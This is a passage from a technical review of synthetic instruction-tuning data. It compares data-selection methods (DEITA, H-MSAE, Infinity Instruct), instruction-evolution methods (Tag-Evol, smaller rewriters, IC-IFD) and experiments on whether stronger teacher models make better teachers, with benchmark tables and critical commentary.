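Liu and colleagues first tested each measure separately. Their main pool had about 300,000 examples from ShareGPT, *WizardLM* and UltraChat, a collection of generated conversations. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA student scored 5.84 on MT-Bench after training on 6,000 random examples, 6.27 after training on the 6,000 most complex, and 6.19 after training on the 6,000 with the best answers. In a weaker pool of 100,000, which included Alpaca, random selection gave 4.93 and the trained quality scorer gave 5.67. Choosing the longest answers did almost as well as the scorer, at 5.65.

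The combined method gave these results with the same base model:

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 6,000 | 5.84 | 73.91 |
| WizardLM | 70,000 | 6.35 | 75.31 |
| Vicuna | 125,000 | 6.39 | 82.11 |
| DEITA | 6,000 | 6.46 | 77.08 |
| DEITA | 10,000 | 6.60 | 78.01 |

DEITA slightly beat WizardLM on both tests with less than a tenth of the data, though Vicuna stayed ahead on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, training on 3,000 selected examples worked about as well as training on all 300,000, and performance eventually fell as the selection grew. Four fellow researchers also compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which student had written them. They preferred DEITA's answers in 34% of cases and those of the student trained on the random selection in 23%. Between DEITA and Vicuna, they saw no significant difference in 77% of cases.

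On four multiple-choice tests, a model trained on 10,000 selected examples averaged 64.3, and one trained on 10,000 random examples averaged 60.1. WizardLM's four listed scores average 60.4. The paper instead gives the average as 58.96, which is the model's average over the nine tests in *WizardLM*.

There are reasons to discount DEITA's lead somewhat. Its pool already contained *WizardLM*'s data, so DEITA could take the best of it and add examples from elsewhere. The student also went through the selected data six times, so DEITA saved less computation than the smaller number of examples suggests. The random baseline scored lower on newer base models, even though those models were better. With 10,000 random examples, the AlpacaEval score was 71.5 for LLaMA, 65.2 for Llama 2 and 56.9 for Mistral-7B. Poor training settings might explain this, and they would exaggerate DEITA's advantage on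 the newer models.

A later test was much less favourable. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tülu 3's training data and trained three sizes of Qwen3 on them. The scores are averages over nine tests.

| Student | Random 50,000 | DEITA's 50,000 | H-MSAE's 50,000 | All 939,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 43.33 | 44.10 | 46.31 | 44.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.54 | 55.18 | 58.18 | 57.15 |
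| Qwen3 8B | 57.33 | 57.72 | 61.61 | 56.51 |

DEITA performed about as well as random selection. The examples it chose had a slightly lower average score than the random ones on DEITA's own quality scorer (3.78 against 3.85), and their embeddings were less spread out. The complexity score may be the cause. DEITA adds up the scores for each turn in a conversation, so a long conversation can rank at the top even if its answers are mediocre.

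This test supports the idea of selecting data more than it supports DEITA's particular rule. H-MSAE, Cui and colleagues' own method, uses DEITA's quality scorer but not its complexity scorer. It replaces the fixed similarity limit with thousands of concepts learned from the embeddings, and gives less credit to each further example of the same concept. It also limits how many examples it takes from each range of lengths. In a separate experiment with the smallest student, removing the quality scores lowered the average from 46.8 to 45.4.

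### Harder instructions on the same topics

Selection can't add topics that are missing from the pool, and in-depth rewriting adds few. *Tag-Evol* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts with a request to reverse a string of characters. After three rounds of Evol-Instruct, the string has to be hexadecimal, the method has to be recursive, and the answer has to include an analysis of the running time. The task has more requirements, but the student still trains on reversing a string.

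To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o tag the topics and skills in 50 instructions from each round. The number of different tags indicates variety, and the average number of tags per instruction indicates difficulty.

| | Seeds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tags, Evol-Instruct | 45 | 61 | 66 | 62 |
| Different tags, Tag-Evol | 45 | 60 | 69 | 103 |
| Tags per instruction, Evol-Instruct | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.30 | 2.44 |
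| Tags per instruction, Tag-Evol | 2.12 | 2.44 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

With Evol-Instruct, variety rose in the first round and then hardly changed, though the sample is small.

Asking the model for something new, as *WizardLM*'s in-breadth prompt does, helps less than one might expect. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for 200 batches of five exam questions in biology and computer science, each in a fresh conversation. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The share was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. The model can't avoid earlier ideas that aren't in its context, so it keeps returning to the most probable ones.

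Rejecting any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.85 necessarily brought the share of near-duplicates to zero, because Lingo and Chhajer define a near-duplicate by the same threshold. The number of groups the packaging ideas form is more informative. Rejection alone left 9 groups, and there were 18 when the prompt also listed recent ideas, overused areas and thinly covered categories. But this result depends on the minimum group size. When a group could have as few as three members, plain prompting produced more groups than the full method.

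Strict filtering can also hurt performance. For the exam questions, raising the limit from 0.85 to 0.90 increased a small classifier's training data from 54 examples to 164 and its F1 score from 12.7 to 44.9. With so few examples, quantity mattered more than avoiding repetition.

Starting from real text is another way to keep variety. In *Generative Data Refinement*, a 2025 paper on rewriting real data, conversations that a model wrote from scratch formed several dense clusters, while rewrites of real ones were slightly more varied than the originals. This gives instruction evolution an advantage over plain generation, provided that the seeds are varied. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that mixing data from several models also reduces the narrowing that occurs when a student learns from only one. Without such measures, the student may end up narrower than its teacher. *Is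 Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that students can amplify a teacher's lack of variety as well as inherit it.

### Tag-Evol: borrowing topics from other seeds

Tag-Evol gives the rewriter specific material to add. A model first describes each instruction in the seed dataset, starting with broad aspects such as task type and then listing specific tags. For each seed, the rewriter receives a random batch of tags from the whole dataset and a budget $b$. It chooses $b$ tags that suit the instruction, plans how to work them in, writes the new version and checks it for inconsistencies.

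Difficulty depends on the tag budget, so instructions don't need repeated rewriting. The researchers used budgets of 1, 3 and 5 tags for mathematics and 3, 5 and 7 for code. They started from the original seed each time, so a defect in the three-tag version can't carry over into the five-tag version.

In the comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrote all the instructions and wrote all the answers. The scores are averages over general, mathematical and programming tests.

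| Student | Seeds alone | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct | Tag-Evol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.9 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6 | 47.4 | 48.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 61.7 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest student, three rounds of Evol-Instruct were no better than the seeds alone, despite providing three times as much data. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model had already learned what the seeds cover, and that new combinations of topics gave it more to learn. The results are consistent with that, but Tag-Evol's instructions also had more tags each, so the benefit might come from difficulty as much as from variety.

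Tag-Evol takes its tags only from the seed dataset, so it can recombine existing topics but cannot add missing ones. The combinations can also be artificial. With five tags, the request to reverse a string also requires the program to convert letters to character codes, double the numbers, and "calculate the position of the third character in the modified string", which is always 3. Such a task counts as harder and more varied because it has more tags.

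### Infinity Instruct: looking for what is missing

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, tried to find the gaps before rewriting anything. They worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and began with about 7 million instructions from public datasets. A model tagged each one with the knowledge and skills it requires. After merging synonyms and dropping tags that occurred fewer than 100 times, they had 21,378 tags. They then selected about 1.2 million seeds by four criteria:

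- **Rare topics.** The instruction has at least one tag that occurs fewer than 200 times. They also took 30% of the instructions with tags that occur 200 to 500 times.
- **Several skills.** It has more than four tags.
- **Poorly learned.** The answer has an unusually high loss under Llama-2-7B, more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean.
- **Hard to learn.** Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on a balanced sample of the data reduces the loss on this answer very little.

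The first criterion misses the rarest topics, because the researchers had already discarded those topics' tags as noise. The two criteria based on loss can select bad answers, because a wrong or garbled answer can have a high loss, as can a correct answer to an unfamiliar question. When Liu and colleagues selected examples by perplexity, which rises with the average loss per token, the student scored only 4.06 on MT-Bench, far below one trained on randomly chosen examples, and many of the selected answers were very short. Du and colleagues use loss as only one of several criteria and have a model check the rewrites afterwards, which should reduce the problem.

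A model then rewrites the seeds with Evol-Instruct and extends them into conversations. A student trained on this data answers a set of test questions, and a stronger model compares its answers with reference answers to identify the student's weaknesses. The stronger model writes new questions to target each weakness, most of them fairly difficult. This focuses training on what the student can't do, but if a reference is wrong and the student is right, the stronger model may diagnose a weakness that doesn't exist.

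The result, Infinity Instruct Subject, has about 1.5 million instructions. The next table compares Llama-3-8B's scores after training on this dataset with its scores after training on others. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, so its scores are much lower than those on the original AlpacaEval. Both use a judge model to evaluate the answers.

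| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| GenQA | 6.47 million | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Magpie | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Meta's own fine-tuning | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| Infinity Instruct Subject | 1.46 million | 36.2 | 35.3 |

Infinity Instruct's lead is large, and GenQA's low scores show that dataset size alone does not explain it. But Infinity Instruct's answers came from what the researchers call a state-of-the-art model, which they don't name, while much of the older data came from weaker models. Better answers could account for a good part of the gap.

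*Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing* (2026), a later version of the same study, tests the choice of seeds separately. Llama-3-8B scored 6.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 3.9 on Arena-Hard after training on a sample of the selected seeds, compared with 4.5 and 3.5 after training on an equally large random sample of the original 7 million. Selection evidently helped, but very little compared with the 30-point gains from the finished dataset.

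In another experiment, Du and colleagues trained students on sets of 20,000 instructions that differed in depth and coverage. They measured depth by combining the number of tags with the base model's loss. They measured coverage by projecting the embeddings onto a two-dimensional grid and counting the squares that contained at least one instruction. Performance rose with both, and seemed to depend more on coverage. This is the most direct evidence in these papers that a dataset of this size benefits more from new topics than from further rewriting, though the sets may also have differed in other ways.

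### What the scores miss

All three methods measure variety largely by topic, through tags or embeddings, but instructions on very different topics can require the same skill. "A baker sells 12 muffins at \$3 each. How much does she earn?" and "A rocket burns 12 litres of fuel a second. How much does it burn in 3 seconds?" both require multiplying 12 by 3. "How long should I boil an egg?" and "Write a program that calculates how long to boil an egg" are close in topic but require different skills. A selection rule based on similarity might therefore keep both multiplication problems and drop one of the egg questions.

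*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether common diversity measures can distinguish different approaches to a mathematics problem from different wordings of the same approach. None did so reliably beyond coarse surface differences, and changing the embedding model didn't help. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses a more practical standard, comparing 11 measures by how well they predict the performance of students trained on the data. Checking a measure this way requires training many students, which is impractical for most projects.

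Quality scores have a corresponding weakness, because they reflect the preferences of the model behind them. In one of DEITA's examples, the instruction asks only for the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. The first answer names *A Matter Of Resistance: The Struggle for Social Justice and Human Rights in India's 1940s*, and ChatGPT gives it a quality score of 2. The next version adds general praise of the book and gets a 3. The following two add more praise but drop the first part of the title, and get a 4 and a 5. The scores rose even though the title changed, which means at least one version must have it wrong.

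The complexity scores show a similar pattern. One rewrite of the birthday wish mentions dogs, cats, birds and reptiles, and scores 2. The next is much the same request in grander language ("canines, felines, avians, or cold-blooded creatures"), and scores 4.

Cui and colleagues found that the quality scorer tends to score shorter examples higher when it compares different instructions, so the scorers do not simply reward length. But the scorers were trained only on ChatGPT's rankings, and nobody checked the answers in those rankings for accuracy, so DEITA can rank a confident wrong answer near the top.

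## Is a stronger teacher a better teacher? Experiments that swap the teacher

Most of the datasets described so far come from the strongest model the researchers could get, on the assumption that a stronger model is a better teacher. Testing this means changing only the teacher, which is difficult because the same model often both rewrites the instructions and answers them. *WizardLM*'s test with Llama-2 could not separate these two jobs, but later experiments changed the model for one job at a time. A small model often rewrites instructions at least as well as a large one for a round or two. When the teacher writes the answers, the benefit of a stronger model depends largely on whether the student could already solve the problems by itself.

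### Small and large rewriters

Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, compared rewriters of about 8 and 70 billion parameters from the same model families. Each rewrote the same seeds from Alpaca, GSM8K and Code Alpaca with slightly modified Evol-Instruct prompts. One fixed model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote all the answers. The researchers also applied the prompts in a fixed order instead of at random, so that both rewriters had to make the same kind of change to each instruction. They then trained six students on one round of rewrites. These are the results with rewriters from the Qwen2 family:

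| Student | IFEval, 72B rewriter | IFEval, 7B rewriter | GSM8K, 72B rewriter | GSM8K, 7B rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20.15 | 25.32 | 46.93 | 47.31 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 35.67 | 36.41 | 44.81 | 48.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.74 | 43.81 | 53.83 | 56.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.75 | 38.92 | 63.76 | 63.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.41 | 34.75 | 65.43 | 68.76 |
| InternLM-2-7B | 41.96 | 44.12 | 65.28 | 66.87 |

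The IFEval figures use strict scoring. For Llama-3-8B, the small rewriter's lead of four points amounts to about 23 of the 541 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the large rewriter leads instead (36.41 against 34.75), although the small one is slightly ahead under looser scoring (39.93 against 39.00).

Any one of these differences could be chance, but most of them favor the small rewriter. With rewriters from the Llama-3.1 family, all six students did better on IFEval when the small model was used. Overall, the small rewriters gave better results in 11 of 12 comparisons on IFEval and 9 of 12 on HumanEval. The small Llama model was also better at inventing constraints for AutoIF.

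It even did better with the general initial prompt of Auto Evol-Instruct. This seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 rewrote instructions much better than GPT-3.5 under Auto Evol-Instruct. But GPT-3.5 was older as well as weaker than GPT-4, while Hui and colleagues compared models of the same generation. Perhaps rewriting requires a certain level of ability but benefits little from more, and a good 8-billion-parameter model had reached that level by 2024. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models with about 7 billion parameters carry out Tag-Evol well, and they credit the tags, which specify what the rewriter must add.

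### Why the small models' rewrites worked better

Hui and colleagues measured the probability the two Llama models assigned to their most likely next token while rewriting. The 70-billion-parameter model assigned it a higher probability, so it generates that token more often and its rewrites vary less. They think this is a side effect of following instructions well, which narrows the range of wordings a model is likely to use.

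Their own data suggest that too little randomness is at most part of the explanation. A model's temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one, and at temperature 0 it never does. If too little randomness were holding the large rewriter back, raising its temperature should help, but going from 0 to 0.9 lowered the HumanEval score of a 3-billion-parameter student from 37.20 to 34.76. The small rewriter was also ahead when both models were at temperature 0, by 39.63 to 37.20, though that is a difference of only four problems.

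Another possibility is that the small model makes instructions harder than it was told to. *WizardLM*'s prompts call for a small increase in difficulty, and a model that follows instructions well will make only a small one. Given the seed "Give three tips for staying healthy", the large model added that the tips should be actionable and suit a moderate lifestyle, which hardly changes the task. The small model added that the person has no time for exercise and can't restrict their diet, which rules out the two obvious answers.

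The difficulty ratings fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated Alpaca's instructions 27.6 for difficulty on average. One round with the small Llama model raised this to 66.4, while the large one reached 52.9 after one round and 68.2 after two. One round with the small model therefore raised difficulty about as much as two with the large one. This difference may account for most of the small model's advantage in mathematics. The mathematics instructions from its first round and the large model's second round were similarly difficult (48.9 and 47.1), and Llama-3-8B scored 63.4 on GSM8K when trained on the first set and 64.6 when trained on the second. On IFEval, training on the small model's instructions still gave a score three points higher at similar difficulty.

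### The third round and IC-IFD

A rewriter that overshoots should also be the first to go too far. Hui and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the data from each of three rounds, with these results (MBPP is another set of short programming problems):

| Test | Rewriter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 8B | 35.49 | 36.78 | 33.09 |
| IFEval | 70B | 33.83 | 32.53 | 35.12 |
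| HumanEval | 8B | 48.17 | 48.78 | 44.51 |
| HumanEval | 70B | 43.90 | 42.07 | 43.29 |
| MBPP | 8B | 37.60 | 39.40 | 40.80 |
| MBPP | 70B | 36.20 | 36.60 | 37.20 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 63.38 | 64.82 | 65.88 |
| GSM8K | 70B | 63.00 | 64.59 | 64.75 |

By the third round, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated nearly 70% of the small model's general instructions "very hard". The student's IFEval score fell by almost four points, to below its score with the large rewriter. Its HumanEval score also fell, but its MBPP and mathematics scores kept improving, so the damage to programming skills is less certain.

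Hui and colleagues blame instructions that had become too complex to understand. Some were probably broken rather than hard. A reward model scored each rewrite as a response to the rewriting prompt. Scores for the small model's general instructions fell each round (1.59, 1.54, 1.42), while the large model's ended about where they began.

Which rewriter works better also depends on the student's size. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5 students, those with 3 to 72 billion parameters scored higher on IFEval when trained on the small rewriter's instructions. Those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion did slightly better with the large rewriter's, perhaps because the small rewriter's instructions were too difficult for them.

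To find the useful instructions in an overcooked round, Hui and colleagues adapted an existing score called IFD, short for instruction-following difficulty. Let $L(A \mid Q)$ be a model's average loss per token on the answer $A$ when it has seen the instruction $Q$, let $L(A)$ be its loss on the answer without the instruction, and let $L(Q)$ be its loss on the instruction itself. Then

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)} \qquad\qquad \text{IC-IFD} = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(Q)\, L(A)}$$

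A low IFD means that the instruction makes the answer easy to predict, so the model has little to learn from the pair. A high IFD is supposed to mark a useful example, but a muddled instruction also produces one because it doesn't help predict the answer. IC-IFD (instruction complex-aware IFD) therefore divides IFD by $L(Q)$, which tends to be high for convoluted text.

Suppose a clear instruction has $L(A \mid Q) = 1.0$, $L(A) = 2.0$ and $L(Q) = 2.0$, and a muddled one has $L(A \mid Q) = 1.4$, $L(A) = 2.0$ and $L(Q) = 4.0$. Ranking by IFD puts the muddled instruction first (0.70 versus 0.50), but ranking by IC-IFD puts the clear one first (0.25 versus 0.175).

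The researchers used each of several metrics to select a quarter of the small model's third-round general instructions, and trained Llama-3-8B on each selection. The IFEval score was 34.0 with IC-IFD, 30.9 with IFD, and 33.1 with all the data. Matching the full dataset with a quarter of it is useful, but IC-IFD's gain over the full dataset is only about five prompts, and the researchers did not compare it with a randomly chosen quarter. Stopping after the second round would also have been better, since that round's data gave 36.8 without any selection.

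Like Infinity Instruct's selection by loss, IC-IFD can also favour wrong answers, because they tend to raise $L(A \mid Q)$.

A more direct approach is to train the rewriter. *Ask to Distill* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions for one particular pair of student and teacher. The student answers each question, and the teacher's feedback on every token of that answer serves as training data. Training the question writer helped whether it started as a copy of the student or of the teacher, so using the stronger model did not make the training unnecessary. With questions from the trained copy of the student, the student scored about 35% on a programming benchmark, compared with the teacher's 33.7%.

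The paper also compares a real mathematics question with a generated one that looks simpler. The student got both wrong, but the generated question produced about 1.5 times as much training signal per token. A question can evidently be useful without looking difficult, which is a problem for methods that select questions by difficulty ratings.

### Twenty answer writers

To compare teachers as answer writers, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, kept the instructions fixed and changed the model that answered them. They tested 20 teachers, from models with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4, mostly on the same 100,000 instructions. The students were five base models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. They evaluated the students on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, both with a GPT-4 model as judge.

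Within a family, a larger answer writer often produced a student that was no better, or even worse. Xu and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox. They repeated part of the experiment with a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, with these average win rates in percent:

| Family of the answer writer | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 13.7 (3B), 21.6 (7B), 21.1 (14B), 20.1 (32B), 31.0 (72B) |
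| Llama 3.1 | 14.3 (8B), 17.9 (70B), 16.3 (405B) |
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 (2B), 24.0 (9B), 25.0 (27B) |

The paradox is narrower than its name suggests. It concerns the middle of the size range, where increasing the teacher from 7 to 32 billion parameters brought no improvement. The smallest model is the worst teacher in each family, and the largest Qwen model is the best teacher overall by a wide margin.

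The two largest Llama models are also hard to tell apart as teachers. The 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 405-billion-parameter model for four of the five small students, but by less than a point each time. When the researchers trained one student on four different random samples of the same data, its score varied by 0.9 points. So the evidence suggests that the larger model was no better as a teacher, but not that it was worse.

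GPT-4 did badly as a teacher. On a separate mix of instructions, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 16.2 when trained on those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were too short to score well with the judge. If so, the experiment partly measures which teacher writes in a style that judges score highly, and a teacher's greater accuracy would add little to its student's score.

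### A measure of fit

Xu and colleagues explain the paradox by compatibility. A university textbook may be excellent and still be of little use to a schoolchild. To predict which answer writer will suit a student without training the student, they define the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives to the answers, and $L$ is the base model's average loss on them before training. A high loss means the student assigns the answers low probability. The constant $\beta$, which the researchers set to 3, controls how much the loss lowers the CAR. Suppose a large teacher's answers have $r = 20$ and $L = 1.2$, and a medium-sized teacher's have $r = 18$ and $L = 0.9$. Their CARs are 4.3 and 4.9, so the medium-sized teacher should be the better choice even though its answers have a lower average reward.

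The researchers then compared the ranking by CAR with the ranking by actual results, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over the five students, the correlation was 0.889 for CAR, 0.871 for the reward score alone and 0.590 for answer length. CAR was the best predictor, but its adjustment for fit added very little to the reward score. With a weaker reward model, the adjustment made the prediction slightly worse on average (0.798 with it, 0.804 without).

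The formula also requires a positive reward. If $r$ is negative, as some reward models' scores are, a worse fit raises CAR by bringing it closer to zero.

Better evidence for compatibility comes from Gemma-2-2B, which averaged 12.9 when trained on answers from its own fine-tuned version, the smallest model in the family, and 11.5 when trained on answers from the largest. This suggests that familiar wording makes answers easier to learn from, though the pairing has no practical use, because anyone who has the fine-tuned version doesn't need to train another.

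### A student's own solutions against GPT-5.2's

In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested mathematics, which Xu and colleagues did not. They had their main student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempt 100,000 problems eight times each. For each problem it solved at least once, they kept one solution with a correct final answer, which left about 34,000 problems. They also collected three other sets of solutions to these problems: the original dataset's, the student's as edited by GPT-5.2, and new ones GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch.

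The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests after training on each version. A low perplexity means that the student model assigns high probability to the tokens in the solutions.

| Solutions | Reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from scratch | 1.88 | 2.69 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| Original dataset | 1.78 | 1.89 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
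| Student's, edited by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Student's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 22.7 | 37.1 |

The order in the last column is exactly the reverse of the order by reward score. The paradox in the title is that solutions with higher reward scores produce a worse student.

Under ordinary fine-tuning, the pattern largely disappears, and GPT-5.2's own solutions come out slightly ahead. Dynamic fine-tuning, the method from *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight in training, while one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 1%. This protects the student from text it finds unlikely, but that text is also where a teacher differs from the student. Part of the paradox may therefore arise because dynamic fine-tuning mostly ignores what is new to the student in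 GPT-5.2's solutions.

The results for other students are similar. With dynamic fine-tuning, all four students in the study did better when trained on their own solutions than on those GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch. With ordinary fine-tuning, two students did better with each source. But dynamic fine-tuning gave better results overall, so a trainer would have good reason to use it and would then encounter the paradox.

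Qian and colleagues attribute the effect to style. GPT-5.2 packs several steps into one line of dense notation, while the student writes them out with words in between. To test this explanation, they had a stronger model correct the student's solutions while imitating the student's style. With dynamic fine-tuning, the student's accuracy rose to 38.2 when GPT-5.2 made the corrections and to 39.1 when Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger relative of the student, made them. Both results were better than training on the student's own solutions, which suggests that a stronger model's corrections help when they are written in a style familiar to the student.

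One problem that needed such a correction asks for Anna's age, $a$, given a convoluted relation to the age, $k$, of Kati, a high school student. The right equation is $5a = 8k + 5$, but the student derived $5a = 8k - 3$. It then tried $k = 13$, 14 and 15, got fractions, and found that $k = 16$ gives $a = 25$. The correct equation also gives $a = 25$, with $k = 15$, so the faulty solution passed the final-answer check. GPT-5.2's ordinary edit corrected the equation but replaced the trials with an argument about divisibility by 5, while the larger Qwen model corrected the equation and kept the trials.

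In an appendix, Qian and colleagues discuss findings that favour strong teachers. For OpenMathInstruct-2, a large dataset of mathematics solutions from 2024, a stronger teacher's data beat the same amount from a weaker one. Qian and colleagues note that the project put all solutions in one concise format and cleaned up dense arithmetic, which removed much of the difference in style. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a weak, cheap teacher can be the better choice for a fixed computing budget because it produces more solutions. When the number of solutions was equal, the stronger teacher sometimes did better. Qian and colleagues conclude that a strong teacher's data is not harmful in itself. Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by undoing the formatting in OpenMathInstruct-2.

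They say less about how they chose their own problems. The student had solved each of the 34,000 problems at least once in eight attempts. The comparison left out the other 66,000 or so, on which GPT-5.2 could have taught the student something new.

### Problems the student cannot solve

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) examined this kind of selection in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. Earlier experiments had suggested that small students learn poorly from much stronger teachers, but had used only problems that both the strong and the weak teacher solved. This makes the comparison of their explanations fairer, but it removes the strong teacher's main advantage. Kajitsuka and colleagues also measured the students before training and found that training had made most of them worse at mathematics, whichever teacher they had, so the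 earlier experiments had mostly been comparing how much worse the students became.

For their own comparison, they chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by an average of more than 30 percentage points, and they built each teacher's training set from every problem that teacher solved. Training now helped on most tasks. On tasks where one teacher was much stronger, such as sorting words and closing nested brackets, its students did better than the other teacher's students or about as well.

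In the comparison of a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, the smallest students seemed to learn better from the smaller teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks where training helped. The test sets were small, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used only the problems that both teachers had solved, they found that the stronger teacher had helped mainly by supplying more correct examples, and much less by explaining them better.

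The largest advantage for a strong teacher comes from a task that the student could barely do. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) introduces VeruSyn, a method for generating Rust programs together with proofs that they are correct. A tool called Verus checks each proof, which keeps wrong ones out of the data. The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, first trained on 6.9 million verified programs, most of them short. It then trained on a few thousand logs of a stronger model working through a proof, including its reasoning and failed attempts.

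The researchers produced these logs with either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. The test had 560 proof tasks from real systems, and a task counted as solved if any of 100 attempts passed the verifier. In the second column, the model could also try to repair its failed proofs.

| Model | Solved | Solved with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Student without any logs | 15% | 20% |
| Student with o4-mini's logs | 15% | 22% |
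| Student with Claude Sonnet 4.5's logs | 39% | 49% |
| o4-mini itself | 15% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself | 46% | 54% |

The weaker teacher, o4-mini, contributed almost nothing, probably because the student could already solve as many tasks as it could. The stronger teacher more than doubled the student's score, bringing it close to the teacher's.

The teachers may have differed in more than ability. Only successful logs entered the data, so o4-mini probably supplied fewer. The researchers also say that Claude Sonnet models' logs were particularly informative compared with those of other models they tried. Even if a teacher is very capable, a student has less to imitate when the teacher's logs show little of its reasoning.

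Training on the strong teacher's logs also did some harm. On a separate set of small, algorithmic proofs, the student solved 57% at the first attempt before training on the logs and 18% afterwards. With 100 attempts, its success rate fell only from 79% to 75%. The drop in first-attempt success hardly matters for writing proofs, because the verifier can pick out one correct proof among many, but it would matter a great deal for a chatbot, which usually gets one attempt and has no verifier.

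### Choosing a teacher for a particular student

The two results from 2026 are compatible because the students needed different things. Qian and colleagues' student trained only on problems it could already solve, so a teacher could do little more than tidy or restyle the solutions, and the restyling did harm. The student in the VeruSyn experiments needed proofs it could not find on its own. A stronger teacher therefore helps when it solves many problems that the student and the weaker teachers cannot, and when something reliable checks its answers. If several teachers can all solve the problems, the one whose solutions are most familiar to the student may be the better choice, especially for a small student.

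Neither size nor test scores reliably predict which teacher that will be. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers and students on reasoning problems. Teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor match for a 3-billion-parameter student, but a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also be too weak for a 14-billion-parameter student. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a similar dependence on size by measuring how far a teacher's feedback pushes a student towards success. A 0.6-billion-parameter student got the most useful feedback from itself when it could see a correct solution it had produced. A 1.7-billion-parameter student got the best feedback from an 8-billion-parameter teacher on one of the two tests.

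Which teacher works better can also depend on the stage of training. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from Mistral, the smaller of two teachers gave better results during pretraining, even though the larger was much stronger. In the later stages, including fine-tuning, the models benefited from the more capable teacher.

A trainer can also choose between answers rather than teachers. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) selects, from several correct answers to the same question, the one that should be easiest for the current student to learn. The candidates must all be correct, because the answer most familiar to a student may be one of its own mistakes.

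## What wrong answers do to a student: from imitation of ChatGPT to reasoning traces

Choosing among several correct answers requires a way to tell which answers are correct. Self-Instruct did not check whether its answers were correct, so one of its researchers reviewed 200 of the generated examples by hand. Wang and colleagues report that 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. About a quarter of the examples had a suitable input but still failed, mostly because GPT-3 answered badly.

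The researchers also tested better answers by having the stronger text-davinci-003 rewrite every output for the same instructions and inputs, then fine-tuning GPT-3 again. On 252 new requests, human raters found this student 10% better than the one trained on the original outputs. Adding more of the original data had almost stopped helping after 16,000 instructions. The new outputs were probably more helpful in style as well as more accurate, so fewer mistakes may explain only part of the gain.

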